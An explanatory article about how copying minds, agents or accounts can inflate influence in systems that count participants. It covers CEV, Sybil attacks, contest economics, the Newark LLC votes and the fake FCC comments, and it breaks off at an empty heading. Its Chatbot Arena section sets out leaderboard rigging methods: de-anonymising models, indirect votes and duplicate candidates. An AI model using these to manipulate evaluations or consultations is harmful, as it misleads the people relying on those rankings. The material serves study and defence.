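# Copying oneself to gain influence over AI systems that count copies

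## What does it mean for an AI system to count copies?

If an AI system gives every participant in a shared decision an equal say, a participant can gain influence by copying itself, because each new mind or account gets its own say. Philosophers mainly discuss this in relation to digital minds, which run as software. A closely related problem in computer science is the Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by controlling many identities that a system counts as separate participants.

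Suppose Ana is an upload, a digital mind that engineers made by scanning and emulating a particular human brain. She owns a house, and an AI assistant manages her affairs. Ana then copies herself. Both resulting minds remember buying the house and call themselves Ana. After some weeks, one wants to sell the house and the other wants to keep it. The assistant does whatever most Anas want, so with one on each side it does nothing. The Ana who wants to sell then makes two more copies of herself. An hour later, they still share her opinion. The assistant counts again, finds three for selling and one against, and puts the house on the market.

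All four running minds, including the original, are called copies. A fork is the event in which one mind becomes two or more copies. The four Anas belong to one lineage, meaning all the copies descended from one original person or mind. The assistant's principal is the person whose instructions and interests it serves. Before the first fork that was plainly Ana, but nobody has told the assistant whether its principal is now one of the copies or all of them together. Its majority rule is a case of per-copy weighting, which gives each copy one full unit of say. The result changed because one side could run more minds, although nobody had lied to the assistant or offered a new argument about the house.

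One person can open several accounts with the same service, and an operator can start a second instance of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) from the same files. Nobody can copy a person this way today. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list easy and exact reproduction among the basic features of software and expect digital minds to inherit it. A population of digital minds could then grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries, as long as there was enough hardware. They discuss digital minds mainly as a future possibility, but allow that such minds might already exist to a very limited extent.

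### Where the count comes in

A copy-counting system is an AI system whose decisions depend on how many copies want something or would benefit from it. Ana's assistant became one because its principal was copied. Its designers had one person in mind, and they could have chosen another rule for handling several copies, such as obeying the longest-running copy or refusing to sell until all of them agreed. A system can also count copies without an explicit majority rule. If an assistant tries to satisfy its principal as much as possible and regards all four Anas as its principal, it will weigh the three a sale would please against the one it would disappoint.

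Other systems serve a whole population and add up what its members want or how well they fare, without a vote. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a universal basic income in a world where digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do. If those minds reproduce quickly, an equal stipend for everyone falls below what a human needs to survive. A copy counts in such a system just by existing and having needs, whatever the reason for making it.

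Some AI systems run votes or consultations. A city might ask one to collect residents' comments on a building plan and report how many people hold each view. Shulman and Bostrom anticipate political contests decided by who can afford the most "voting-clones", but a consultation like this is easier to manipulate because the system may be unable to check who sent each comment. Someone who cannot copy herself can invent residents instead, which may require only e-mail addresses, whereas swaying Ana's assistant requires minds that it will accept as Ana.

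### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is one proposal for an AI that would act on the combined wishes of a population. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes it as the goal for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean roughly what a person would want with better knowledge and more thought. For example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B. The AI would work out such volitions for humankind, taking into account the people we wish we were and how we would develop together, and would act where the extrapolated wishes agree.

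The number of people matters in this scheme, though less simply than in an election. Coherence, Yudkowsky's term for strong agreement among the extrapolated wishes, rises as more people actively agree and falls as more disagree. It also rises when their wishes are stronger and more settled, so 10% of humanity with firm wishes might offset 60% with muddled ones. Later in the same essay, he treats these rules as features that people might want in the world they end up living in, and no longer as a fixed part of the starting procedure. We therefore can't calculate from the essay how much difference one extra person would make.

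Yudkowsky only briefly discusses who counts. He raises the problem of defining an "individual" and answers that the programmers should start from "humanity's billions as they exist today". The majority volition can then decide whether to admit chimpanzees in a later round. He also considers infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. He mentions uploads only in passing, for instance among the things about the future that might shock people now, and never discusses copied people. The closest he comes to discussing strategic behaviour is a remark that he would like his own choices to play a role in the extrapolation, but not in a way that tempted him to manipulate his extrapolated vote.

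In 2004 the omission made no difference, because counting living humans and counting lineages gave the same number. The two counts differ if someone can copy themselves before the AI counts. Suppose that uploads count as existing humans, and that at the time of the count there are eight billion copies of Ana and eight billion other people. Her lineage then supplies half of the minds that the AI extrapolates. Extrapolation offers some protection, because the AI would act on what the copies would want after long reflection, and Ana may then want nothing unusual. But the starting population also helps to choose the procedure that replaces the first one. Yudkowsky concedes that a bloc of 80% might vote to disenfranchise the remaining 20%, and calls this "a real possibility". A lineage that made up 80% of the population could do the same to everyone else.

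*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the reference site Arbital, includes only "currently existing humans" and gives equal weight to the seven people in one of its examples. It does not mention copies either, but it gives reasons for its boundary. It excludes animals partly because their extrapolated wishes might be dreadful and partly because they cannot withdraw their support from the project. It excludes the dead because "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people can agree on without haggling. It includes small children and uncontacted tribes because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and ignoring them would be unkind.

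These reasons conflict when applied to Ana's copies. The copies would be around to protest and would live in that future, which are reasons to count them. But "everyone now alive" is a simple line only while people agree on how many are alive, and they no longer agree once there are four Anas. The line has critics even without copies. One commenter on the Arbital article lists several alternatives, including weighting people by their present influence and counting every human who has ever lived.

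### The Sybil attack

Engineers had met a similar problem with computers instead of minds. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied it in peer-to-peer systems, where many computers share work directly with each other. Such systems rely on redundancy. They store a file on several remote machines so that losing one does no harm, or they split a private task among several so that no machine has access to all of it. Both precautions fail if what appear to be several machines are actually one.

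Douceur therefore separates entities, the parties that actually exist, from identities, the names under which they appear on the network. An identity can be as slight as a number derived from a cryptographic key. An honest entity presents one identity and an attacker may present many. (Douceur credits Brian Zill with suggesting the word "Sybil"; an older term, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, was "pseudospoofing".)

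A computer that can observe unfamiliar participants only through their messages has few ways to tell whether two of them are distinct. It can rely on a trusted authority, test the participants itself, or let participants it has already accepted vouch for them. Douceur's paper examines what happens without a trusted authority.

Testing means demanding something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once or storing several large blocks of data. But entities differ in resources. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine that the system must admit can pass as ρ participants, so a data centre with the power of a thousand laptops can pose as a thousand laptops. The system must also test all identities simultaneously. Otherwise, an attacker can pass under one name, free its resources and reuse them to pass under any number of others.

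Requiring a newcomer to have q accepted identities vouch for it works no better. A group of q attackers can vouch for as many invented participants as they like, and a smaller group can do the same if its combined resources match those of q ordinary machines plus one more for each member of the group. If the honest machines do not coordinate when they run their tests, even a single weak attacker can approach them in separate batches of q and collect a new identity from each batch. With 1,000 honest machines and a requirement of ten vouchers, the attacker gets 100 identities. A system designed to tolerate a third of its identities being false could then tolerate only one attacker in every 300 entities.

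Under Douceur's proof, an open system without a central authority can still resist copying if all entities have nearly the same resources, all of them validate all identities at once, and the number of vouchers exceeds the number of faulty participants. He argues that no large system can meet these conditions. His model otherwise favors the defenders, since messages always arrive and nobody can jam the network, which strengthens the negative result. But it also assumes that participants start as strangers, and it excludes direct physical links because a cable to a known machine already identifies that machine.

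The authority can be implicit. Some of the systems that Douceur examines identify a computer by its internet address, so they depend on whoever assigns the addresses, perhaps without their designers having considered this. A change in how addresses work can then remove the protection. Later researchers found few easy alternatives to an authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorts 90 papers by their approach, and about half of them either recommend certification or state the problem without proposing a solution.

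### A false account and a copied person

Ana's manoeuvre resembles a Sybil attack, because the assistant ties influence to a number that one of the parties can raise. Douceur's defences, however, would not stop her. A puzzle test checks that each identity has its own computing power, and four running minds do, so the copies would pass without cheating. An authority that certified one identity per entity would have to certify all four. In Douceur's terms, Ana has made new entities, each with one legitimate identity, rather than forging identities for an existing one.

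If the city deletes an invented resident's account, no one loses a voice, because the person who invented him can still comment under her own name. But a copy of a person may herself be a person, with her own view and perhaps a moral claim to have it heard. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If it is only another instance, the extra votes look more like counterfeits, even though real minds cast them. It is also hard to say which Ana would be the counterfeit, since each remembers buying the house, and picking out the original means picking the one that has been running longest.

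The copier also has less control than someone who invents residents and can give them any opinion. Ana's first fork produced two minds that disagreed within weeks, and either of the new copies might turn against the sale next month. The Ana who wants to sell can choose which mind to duplicate and when, but after that she depends on the copies continuing to agree with her, so she does best if the assistant counts soon after the fork.

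AI agents fall somewhere between these cases. If a user starts ten agents from the same model and orders them all to support the building plan, their ten comments express one person's opinion, much as comments from false accounts would. This is true even if the agents have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. But to the city, their comments can look exactly like those of ten residents, or of ten copies of one resident who have each thought the plan over.

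## When does it pay to copy oneself for more say?

Only one mind opposed the sale of the house, so Ana could have won by making one new copy. Suppose instead that she shares a decision with nine people who all oppose her and cannot copy themselves. Under majority rule, she needs nine new copies to win, which gives her side ten votes against nine. With eight new copies she ties, with fewer she still loses, and a tenth would add nothing.

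Other systems have no threshold for winning. An AI that divides a budget among aims in proportion to how many minds favour each would give Ana's k copies a share of k/(k + 9).

| Ana's copies, herself included | Majority rule | Proportional influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | loses 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 9 | ties | 50% |
| 10 | wins | 53% |
| 91 | wins | 91% |

Under the proportional rule, each new copy increases Ana's influence, but by less than the one before. The second adds about eight percentage points and the ninety-first adds less than a tenth of a point. Ana should therefore stop when the next copy would cost more than the added influence is worth to her. If full control is worth 1,000,000 to her and each running mind costs 100, she stops at 291 copies, which cost 29,100 in total and give her 97% of the influence.

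Majority rule is much cheaper to capture at these prices, since ten copies costing 1,000 bring complete control. It stays this cheap only while opponents can't copy themselves. Once they can, either side can win back the majority by adding more minds, so both have a reason to keep adding them.

### A race between lineages

Economists have a standard model for races of this kind, the Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock. Each contender spends effort to win a prize, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In *The theory of contests*, a survey, Corchón gives the example of two political parties that compete for office by buying advertisements. He notes that the share can also stand for a fraction of the prize, which suits influence that can be divided. The survey doesn't discuss copied minds. This report applies the model to them as an illustration, with invented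 numbers.

Let N lineages compete for influence worth V to each of them. Each copy costs c, and a lineage's influence is proportional to its copies. A lineage with k copies, facing R copies in all the others, ends up with

V × k/(k + R) − ck.

One more copy raises its influence by about V × R/(k + R)², so it keeps copying until that gain has fallen to c. If all the lineages are alike, they end with the same number of copies, and R is (N − 1)k. Substituting this gives V(N − 1)/(N²k) = c, and therefore

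k = V(N − 1)/(N²c).

Suppose the influence is worth V = 1,000,000, there are ten lineages, and each copy costs 100. Each lineage then runs 900 copies. Together they spend 900,000, or 90% of what the influence is worth, and each still holds the 10% share it would have held with one mind. That share is worth 100,000, of which a lineage keeps 10,000 after paying for its copies. Corchón observes that everyone in a symmetric contest would gain from a ban, because the contenders pay only to keep the chances they already had.

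No lineage can escape by refusing to copy itself. If one stays at a single mind while the others run 900 each, its influence is worth about 123. If all the lineages agreed to stay at one mind each, they would save nearly all the money, but any lineage that broke the agreement would be in Ana's original position, with nine opponents and able to gain 97% of the influence.

Total spending stays the same when copying gets cheaper. If the cost per copy falls from 100 to 10, each lineage runs 9,000 copies and the lineages still spend 900,000 in total. The number of rivals has more effect, with total spending rising from half of V for two lineages to 99% of V for a hundred.

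A system's designers can weaken the incentive by making influence rise more slowly than the number of copies. Corchón's version of the formula includes an exponent for this. If influence grows with the square root of the number of copies, four times as many copies bring only twice the weight. Each of the ten lineages then runs 450 copies, and the total bill halves. Voting rules can also make the result depend on what an identity costs.

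### When one lineage copies more cheaply

One lineage may pay less per copy than another because it owns its hardware instead of renting it, or because its minds need less computing power. With two lineages, the same calculation gives the first a share of c₂/(c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is its own cost per copy and c₂ is its rival's. A lineage whose copies cost a quarter as much as its rival's therefore gets 80% of the influence. If the costs are 25 and 100, both lineages spend 160,000, which buys 6,400 copies for the first and 1,600 for the second.

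The cheaper lineage has no reason to want the race stopped, because it keeps 640,000 after costs, more than the 500,000 it would get from an equal split. Its rival keeps 40,000. Corchón finds that a contender gains from a two-sided contest if she values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as her opponent does. The same threshold applies to costs, so any lineage whose copies cost less than about 41% of its rival's could be expected to oppose a limit on copying.

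Adding rivals may do little to stop a lineage with lower copying costs from gaining most of the influence. If nine lineages pay 100 per copy and a tenth pays 25, the tenth ends up with 76% of the influence and the others with less than 3% each. Some lineages may not copy at all. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) show in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* that when three contenders value the prize equally, one stays out if its unit cost is at least the sum of the other two's. Suppose that two lineages pay 25 per copy and a third pays 60. The first two run 20,000 copies between them, so one more copy would bring the third lineage influence worth only about 50, less than the 60 it would pay. The third lineage therefore makes no copies and has only the influence of its existing mind alongside the other 20,000.

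These results also depend on influence being proportional to the number of copies. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) uses a formula that raises the cost ratio to a power. Under the square-root rule, the lineage with a quarter of its rival's cost gets 67% of the influence instead of 80%.

### Copies that change their minds

So far every copy has supported whoever paid for it, but copies can fall out, as the first two Anas did. Disloyalty is especially damaging under majority rule because a copy who defects adds a vote to the other side. Against nine opponents, Ana can force a tie with eight new copies if all of them agree with her. She needs sixteen if a quarter of them vote against her and forty if two-fifths do, and no number is enough if half or more do.

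Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a lineage might keep its copies loyal. It could save a mind's state, test copies of it in staged situations and inspect their software. Every later copy made from that state would start with the same motives. The copies could also agree to be deleted after a short time, before experience changed their values, and be replaced by fresh copies from the saved state. He thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to accept this, for instance that deletion matters little if a nearly identical copy carries on. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

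In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that this would work on a large scale. Species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. Copies who adapt to different jobs may change their values along with their skills, and finding and correcting every change could be expensive. Constantly returning to one saved mind would avoid this drift but lose much of what the copies had learned. Hanson does accept that copies of the same highly trained worker would agree somewhat more easily.

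His objection is strongest against a lineage of copies that must work together for years. In an election, the copies need to agree on only one question on one day, and they can be made the evening before. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election, or the day before a census. Short-lived copies are also cheap, because their maker pays for hardware only until the count is over.

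Schwitzgebel considers making new duplicates wait, for example, seven years before they may vote. This would give copies time to drift apart and make their maker pay for their upkeep in the meantime. If a copy costs 100 a year to run, the wait raises its cost from 100 to 700, and each of the ten lineages in the earlier example runs about 129 copies instead of 900. Together, the lineages still spend 90% of V. Schwitzgebel expects that such a wait could still lead to political chaos after a few election cycles. He is also not reassured by a limit of one fission per person per year, which would allow a thousandfold increase in a decade.

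The model also treats each lineage as a single decision-maker with one budget. If the copies have separate bank accounts, each may prefer that another copy pay for the next one. Corchón describes this free-rider problem for groups in general. When every member enjoys the prize in full, as with a law, and each unit of effort costs the same, a group's total effort does not depend on its size. When the members must divide the prize, the smaller of two groups makes more effort. A lineage of 900 minds that shares its winnings equally would therefore struggle to fund its growth through voluntary payments, since a copy who spends 100 to earn the lineage another 100 gets back about 11 cents.

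A leader might overcome some of this reluctance by shaping what the others believe. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator who cannot order subordinates to spend but can tell each one how much the prize is worth. In one of their examples, two subordinates with unit costs of 10 and 3 face an opponent with a unit cost of 9. By their formulas, the pair wins 82% of the time if the coordinator reports the prize honestly, and 91% if the coordinator exaggerates it to the subordinate with the higher cost and understates it to the other. When the subordinates' costs are equal, no report does better than an honest one. Exact copies would presumably have equal costs, so misreporting the prize would help only after their costs diverged.

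### Copies that earn their keep

In a Tullock contest, effort is useful only for winning the prize. In Corchón's model, people must choose between entering a contest and doing productive work, and they enter until both pay equally well. If V is 1,000,000 and work brings in 10,000, ten contenders enter and each keeps 10,000, the same amount each lineage kept in the race above. A copy doesn't have to choose, because she can work all week and still count as one mind when the system takes a vote.

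A copy's wages reduce the price of her influence. If she costs 100 to run and earns 90, her net cost is 10, and each of the ten lineages runs 9,000 copies. If she earns more than 100, the formula no longer applies, because her maker would profit from copying her even if no votes were held.

Hanson (1994) predicted in *If Uploads Come First* that uploads would reproduce quickly and that wages would fall. Shulman explains that as long as a skilled upload earns more than it costs to rent her hardware, someone can make money by starting another copy. The additional workers lower wages and raise hardware rents until the two are equal. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that copies need no time to grow up, so an upload population might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single mind would have more than a million copies after twenty days, if there were enough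 hardware.

When wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, a working copy earns just enough to pay for the hardware she runs on, so adding her costs her maker nothing overall. Any lineage whose members can find work can then gain political weight almost for free. A lineage that cares even slightly about influence has a reason to run extra copies at a small loss.

But a lineage can gain weight without seeking influence. Suppose Ana is a good accountant and runs 2,000 copies of herself during tax season. If the city consults its residents about a building plan that week and there are 8,000 other residents, a fifth of the people it hears from could be copies of Ana. She didn't make them to influence the plan, so a law against copying for political purposes would not apply to them. The city could also get a very different answer a month later, when the tax returns were filed and the copies were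 no longer running.

This effect would favour the lineages that employers like best. Shulman argues that in a highly competitive market even a modest advantage in productivity could let one lineage outbid the others for hardware, and that superorganisms could come to make up most of the upload population. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* portrays a society where most uploads are temporary copies, deleted after a short task, and employers usually copy whole teams at once. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes competing clans of perhaps billions or trillions of copies, all descended from about 1,000 people. These are forecasts about a speculative technology, and regulation could change the outcome. Shulman and Bostrom argue that where digital minds form an enormous supermajority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control transfer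 payments and the system of property rights.

### Why cheaper minds win the count

Suppose a lineage has a fixed amount of hardware, enough for 1,000 full uploads, and its rivals have 9,000 minds. Under per-copy weighting, it holds 10% of the influence. If it can strip its copies down until each needs a tenth of the computing power, it can run 10,000 of them and hold 53%. Anything in a mind that takes up hardware without helping that mind qualify for a vote therefore reduces the lineage's influence. For example, a copy of Ana who will only ever vote on the house doesn't need her knowledge of music, and removing it would free hardware for more copies.

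Bostrom describes a similar pressure from the labour market. Uploads might find it efficient to buy arithmetic, language or even personal decisions from specialised modules, until no place remained for human-like minds. He allows that minds of roughly human complexity might turn out to be the most efficient, but sees no strong reason to expect it. The labour market at least rewards a mind for being good at something, while a mind in a system that counts copies gains nothing by exceeding the minimum needed to be counted. Designers could raise that minimum, but minds would then tend to cluster just above it.

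Shulman and Bostrom consider minds of every size, from insect-like ones to minds with more computing power than the whole human population. If a system adds up welfare instead of votes, and welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds produce more. The incentive to make small minds is therefore less certain when welfare is counted than under per-copy weighting, where a giant mind gets one vote however many resources it uses.

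A lineage can also save hardware by running its copies slowly instead of simplifying them. Schwitzgebel notes that an AI person who wanted many duplicates might run them at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed, and asks whether each would then deserve a tenth or a hundredth of a vote. If each gets a full vote, a hundred copies at a hundredth of normal speed need about as much hardware as one copy at normal speed. Running copies slowly would also undermine a waiting period. At a hundredth of normal speed, a copy who waits seven years lives through less than 26 days, so she uses little computation and has little time to change her mind.

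### Attacks within a lineage

In the race between lineages, outsiders lose influence when someone else's lineage grows. Ana's manoeuvre hurt only the Ana who wanted to keep the house, because the house belonged to the Anas and nobody else had a say in it. Per-lineage weighting, which gives each lineage one unit of say however many copies it contains, would remove the gain from the race. It would not help the outvoted Ana, because it doesn't settle which copies decide for the lineage. Her opponent could even take over the lineage's vote in the city by copying herself.

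The contest model applies inside a lineage too. Suppose the assistant has 20,000 to divide between two projects, in proportion to the number of Anas who support each, and one Ana backs each project. If a copy costs 100 and each Ana pays for her own copies, each side runs 50 copies and together they spend half the money at stake. If they pay from a joint account, each bears only half the cost of her own copies, so each side runs 100 and together they spend the whole 20,000. Neither side can end the race early by making copies more cheaply, since both run the same kind of mind on the same kind of hardware.

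Counting copies within a lineage can also be useful. Schwitzgebel describes Hanson's idea that someone facing a hard choice, such as whom to marry, could make a thousand duplicates and give them time to think. If 900 reach the same conclusion, she would probably have reached it herself. The count is informative because the duplicates start undecided and work through the question separately. Ana made her extra copies after she had made up her mind, so the assistant learned nothing new from their votes about whether to sell.

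The best time to prevent an attack of this kind is before the first fork, when Ana does not know which side of a later quarrel she will be on. Shulman argues that someone who cares equally about two future copies has a reason to encourage them to care equally about each other. Hanson prefers contracts, and points out that a mind can agree to the terms of its copies' lives before they exist. Ana could have told the assistant in advance to sell the house only if both copies from the first fork agreed, or to make any copy who forked again split her say with the new copies.

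## What has happened where voters or accounts could be manufactured?

Nobody has yet copied a person to win a vote, but people have created extra companies, comments and online accounts in systems that counted each one separately. Researchers have also measured how far the same tactic could move a ranking of AI models.

### Thirty-one companies in Newark

In June 2018 the city of Newark, Delaware, held a referendum on borrowing about $28 million for capital projects. Residents could vote, and so could nonresident property owners, including companies. Baker (2019), in *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections*, explains that a homeowner could get a second vote by transferring the house to a new limited liability company (LLC) and voting on its behalf. Each LLC that owned a parcel of land had its own vote, and a property manager who controlled 31 of them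 reportedly voted 31 times.

The 31 votes did not change the outcome. According to the certified results from the City of Newark (2018), all four questions passed, the closest by 1,471 votes to 702. To defeat it, an opponent would have needed 770 more votes and, under the city's rule, land to go with them. That land would have been expensive for a newcomer, but a manager who already controlled 31 parcels in separate companies had nothing more to buy. A large landowner could add votes more cheaply than anyone else, like a lineage that owns its hardware.

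A smaller count would have been easier to distort. Non-resident owners had their own polling place, where they cast about 117 votes on each question. If the manager voted there, the 31 companies supplied more than a quarter of that group's votes. On the fourth question the non-residents voted 67 to 50 against, while all six of the city's districts voted in favour. Anyone who relied on those figures to learn what non-resident owners thought could have been badly misled, even though the overall result was safe.

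In 2019 Newark's city council unanimously asked the state legislature to let it restrict voting to natural persons. The city's solicitor explained that a natural person meant a real person with a heartbeat. *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* (2019) reports that the change would also limit each individual to one ballot, and that non-resident owners would keep their vote. The League of Women Voters of Delaware (2019) found that many of the state's municipal charters let LLCs vote. These charters often opened referendums to any "person", a word that in law can include a company.

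The heartbeat requirement in Newark's remedy would exclude all uploads, including one who had never copied herself. The other part of the remedy, a limit of one ballot per individual, would not stop Ana if the law treated each of her copies as an individual.

### Millions of comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and apps, or from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office concluded that about 18 million of them were fake.

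A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC on net neutrality at a cost of $4.2 million, or about 49 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Arbel (2021) reported that many used real people's names. Another 9.3 million fakes used invented identities, and The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes 7.7 million of those to a single college student in California who wanted to keep the net neutrality rules. The fakes therefore added millions of apparent supporters to both sides and outnumbered the roughly four million genuine comments by more than four to one.

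The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) notes that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. A sponsor who pays for many supporters can apparently get fabricated ones without asking for them, which makes a rule against deliberate manipulation hard to enforce.

The FCC repealed the rules, but nobody knows whether the fake comments contributed. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, and it is supposed to weigh their arguments rather than count their supporters. If it does, repeating an argument gives it no extra weight. The fake comments could still have influenced anyone who took the totals as a measure of public opinion, including journalists and members of Congress.

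Arbel reports that three firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and agreed to change their practices. This was four years after the consultation. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argued that investigators caught this campaign because it was relatively crude, and that AI was making it possible to write genuine-looking comments at scale. Using real names was also a weakness that invented residents would avoid, since a real person can complain when she finds her name under an opinion she doesn't hold.

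### Vote rigging on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later known as LMArena, is a website that ranks AI language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. A high place on the leaderboard is good publicity for the company that made the model. One visitor can cast many votes, and the site counts each one.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used an offline simulation built from about 1.7 million real votes to estimate how many votes an attacker would need. The attacker first has to recognise the favoured model from its anonymous responses. Simple statistics about word use identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for the favoured model whenever it appears and otherwise abstains.

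| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. One exception was the third-place model, which already had 77,509 votes and took 3,125 more to push down to fourth. Models near the bottom had far fewer votes and were easier to move. The attacker had to enter many more prompts than votes because the site picks models roughly at random, so any particular one seldom appears.

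Huang and colleagues also worked out what such an attack would cost. If it takes N actions, and the site allows each account m of them, the total is

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + cost of the detector,

where ⌈N/m⌉ is the number of accounts needed, rounded up, and the detector is the program that recognises the favoured model. Without any defences one account is enough, each action costs almost nothing, and the attacker pays little beyond the $440 that the detector costs to build.

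Each defence raises one of these terms. If the site limits each account to 100 prompts, moving the fifth-placed model to first takes 2,060 accounts, and as many phone numbers if each account requires one. Huang and colleagues estimate that refusing repeated prompts would add about $2.20 to each action, or about $453,000 for the same climb, because the attacker would have to train a new detector every time. The estimate doesn't hold for a company promoting its own model, because it could mark the model's answers in a way only it could recognise. Huang and colleagues also concede that no defence of this kind would stop a rich attacker who hired real people to vote.

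An attacker can do better by using the battles in which the favoured model doesn't appear. The site estimates all the models' scores together, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, under which A beats B with probability

eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are their scores. A vote for some third model over B lowers B's score, and this can lift A above B although nobody has voted on A. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested attacks that use every vote in this way. With 20,000 votes under ideal conditions, they raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who voted only when the favoured model appeared. The method still gained five or six places when that model never appeared at all.

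Those conditions favored the attacker, because it knew which models it was judging. In a smaller test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess each model's identity from its answers while other people were also voting. Two versions of the method gained about five and three places on average. In a separate test, 100,000 honest votes typically reduced the gain by only about one place.

Catching the attacker is also difficult. A site can compare each user's votes with those of ordinary users, but an attacker who votes according to the public ranking whenever the favoured model is absent will look ordinary. Huang and colleagues suggest showing users a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who votes by it can be detected. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past record,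 and their attacks still gained more than six places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes that disagreed with the majority.

Small manipulations can matter because the leading models have such similar scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top.

When Huang and colleagues published their results in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to rig its leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, since a careful attacker would look like an ordinary voter. The site already had bot detection and limits on use, and the operators were adding a login. Both teams had reported the weakness to the operators in 2024.

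### Copying the candidates

A company can also gain by entering more candidates. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a company submitting identical copies of one model. They treated the published scores as each model's true quality, generated new votes at random from those scores, and recorded the best place any copy reached. With one extra copy, some models rose seven places or more. The copies are equally good, but luck in the voting gives some higher scores than others, and the company can advertise the highest. A lineage could do the same by entering several copies for a job or a prize and presenting the winner as typical.

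Copying somebody else's model can help even more. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain this with the Borda count, a voting rule that behaves much like the leaderboard's formula. Suppose five residents rank building plans, and each resident gives a plan one point for every plan they rank below it. Three residents prefer plan B to plan A, so B wins by three points to two. A supporter of A then enters plan C, a slightly worse imitation of A. B's three supporters rank the plans B, A, C, and A's two supporters rank them A, C, B. Plan A now wins by seven points to six, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

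Fleisig and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 real votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for another whose copies would help it most, typically one that lost to it but beat its rivals. Adding ten copies usually raised the favoured model by one to seven places. The largest gain was 15 places, which took one model from 19th to fourth. They assumed each copy would perform exactly like the original, and they did not try the attack on the live site. They expect the amount of manipulation needed to grow roughly in proportion to the number of votes on a leaderboard.

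A third method is for a group to choose prompts that suit its favourite model and then vote sincerely, without adding candidates. Checking only whether each voter is real and sincere would not detect this. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when researchers added battles in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Combining favourable prompts with copied models moved one model by 45 places.

One possible remedy is to give low positions less weight. Under the harmonic version of the Borda count, a first place earns one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third of a point. Plan B still beats A after the imitation enters, by about 3.67 points to 3.5, and A's supporters need three imitations to win. On the leaderboard data, a similar change cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

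Two Pacific island countries have used these rules in elections. Some elections in Kiribati use the ordinary Borda count, and the political scientist Benjamin Reilly, cited by Fleisig and colleagues, found that politicians there nominated extra candidates strategically and that it worked. In Nauru, which uses the harmonic version, the same tactics seem to have been much less effective.

### Moltbook

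Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in early 2026 and advertised 1.5 million agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz inspected its database and found about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing prevented one person from registering an enormous number. The Daily Wire reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had registered about 500,000 himself, a third of the advertised total. Without those accounts, the average falls to about 59.

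Moltbook also had no way to distinguish an agent's posts from those of a person pretending to be one, according to a later report by Fortune (2026). The report describes how Nagli obtained login details that would have let him pose as any agent on the site. He helped Moltbook repair the security holes, but this did not establish how many independent participants the site had. Its own count passed 1.6 million within days.

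No decision depended on Moltbook's membership, so the inflated number mainly misled people about how much independent activity there was. The number would matter more if someone asked an AI to summarise what agents on the site wanted. If the AI counted every agent as a separate opinion and the agents posted as instructed, one owner with 500,000 agents would have as much influence as about 8,500 other owners with the average number of agents. Counting owners instead would correct this, but would also ignore any agent whose views differed from its owner's.

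### AI swarms

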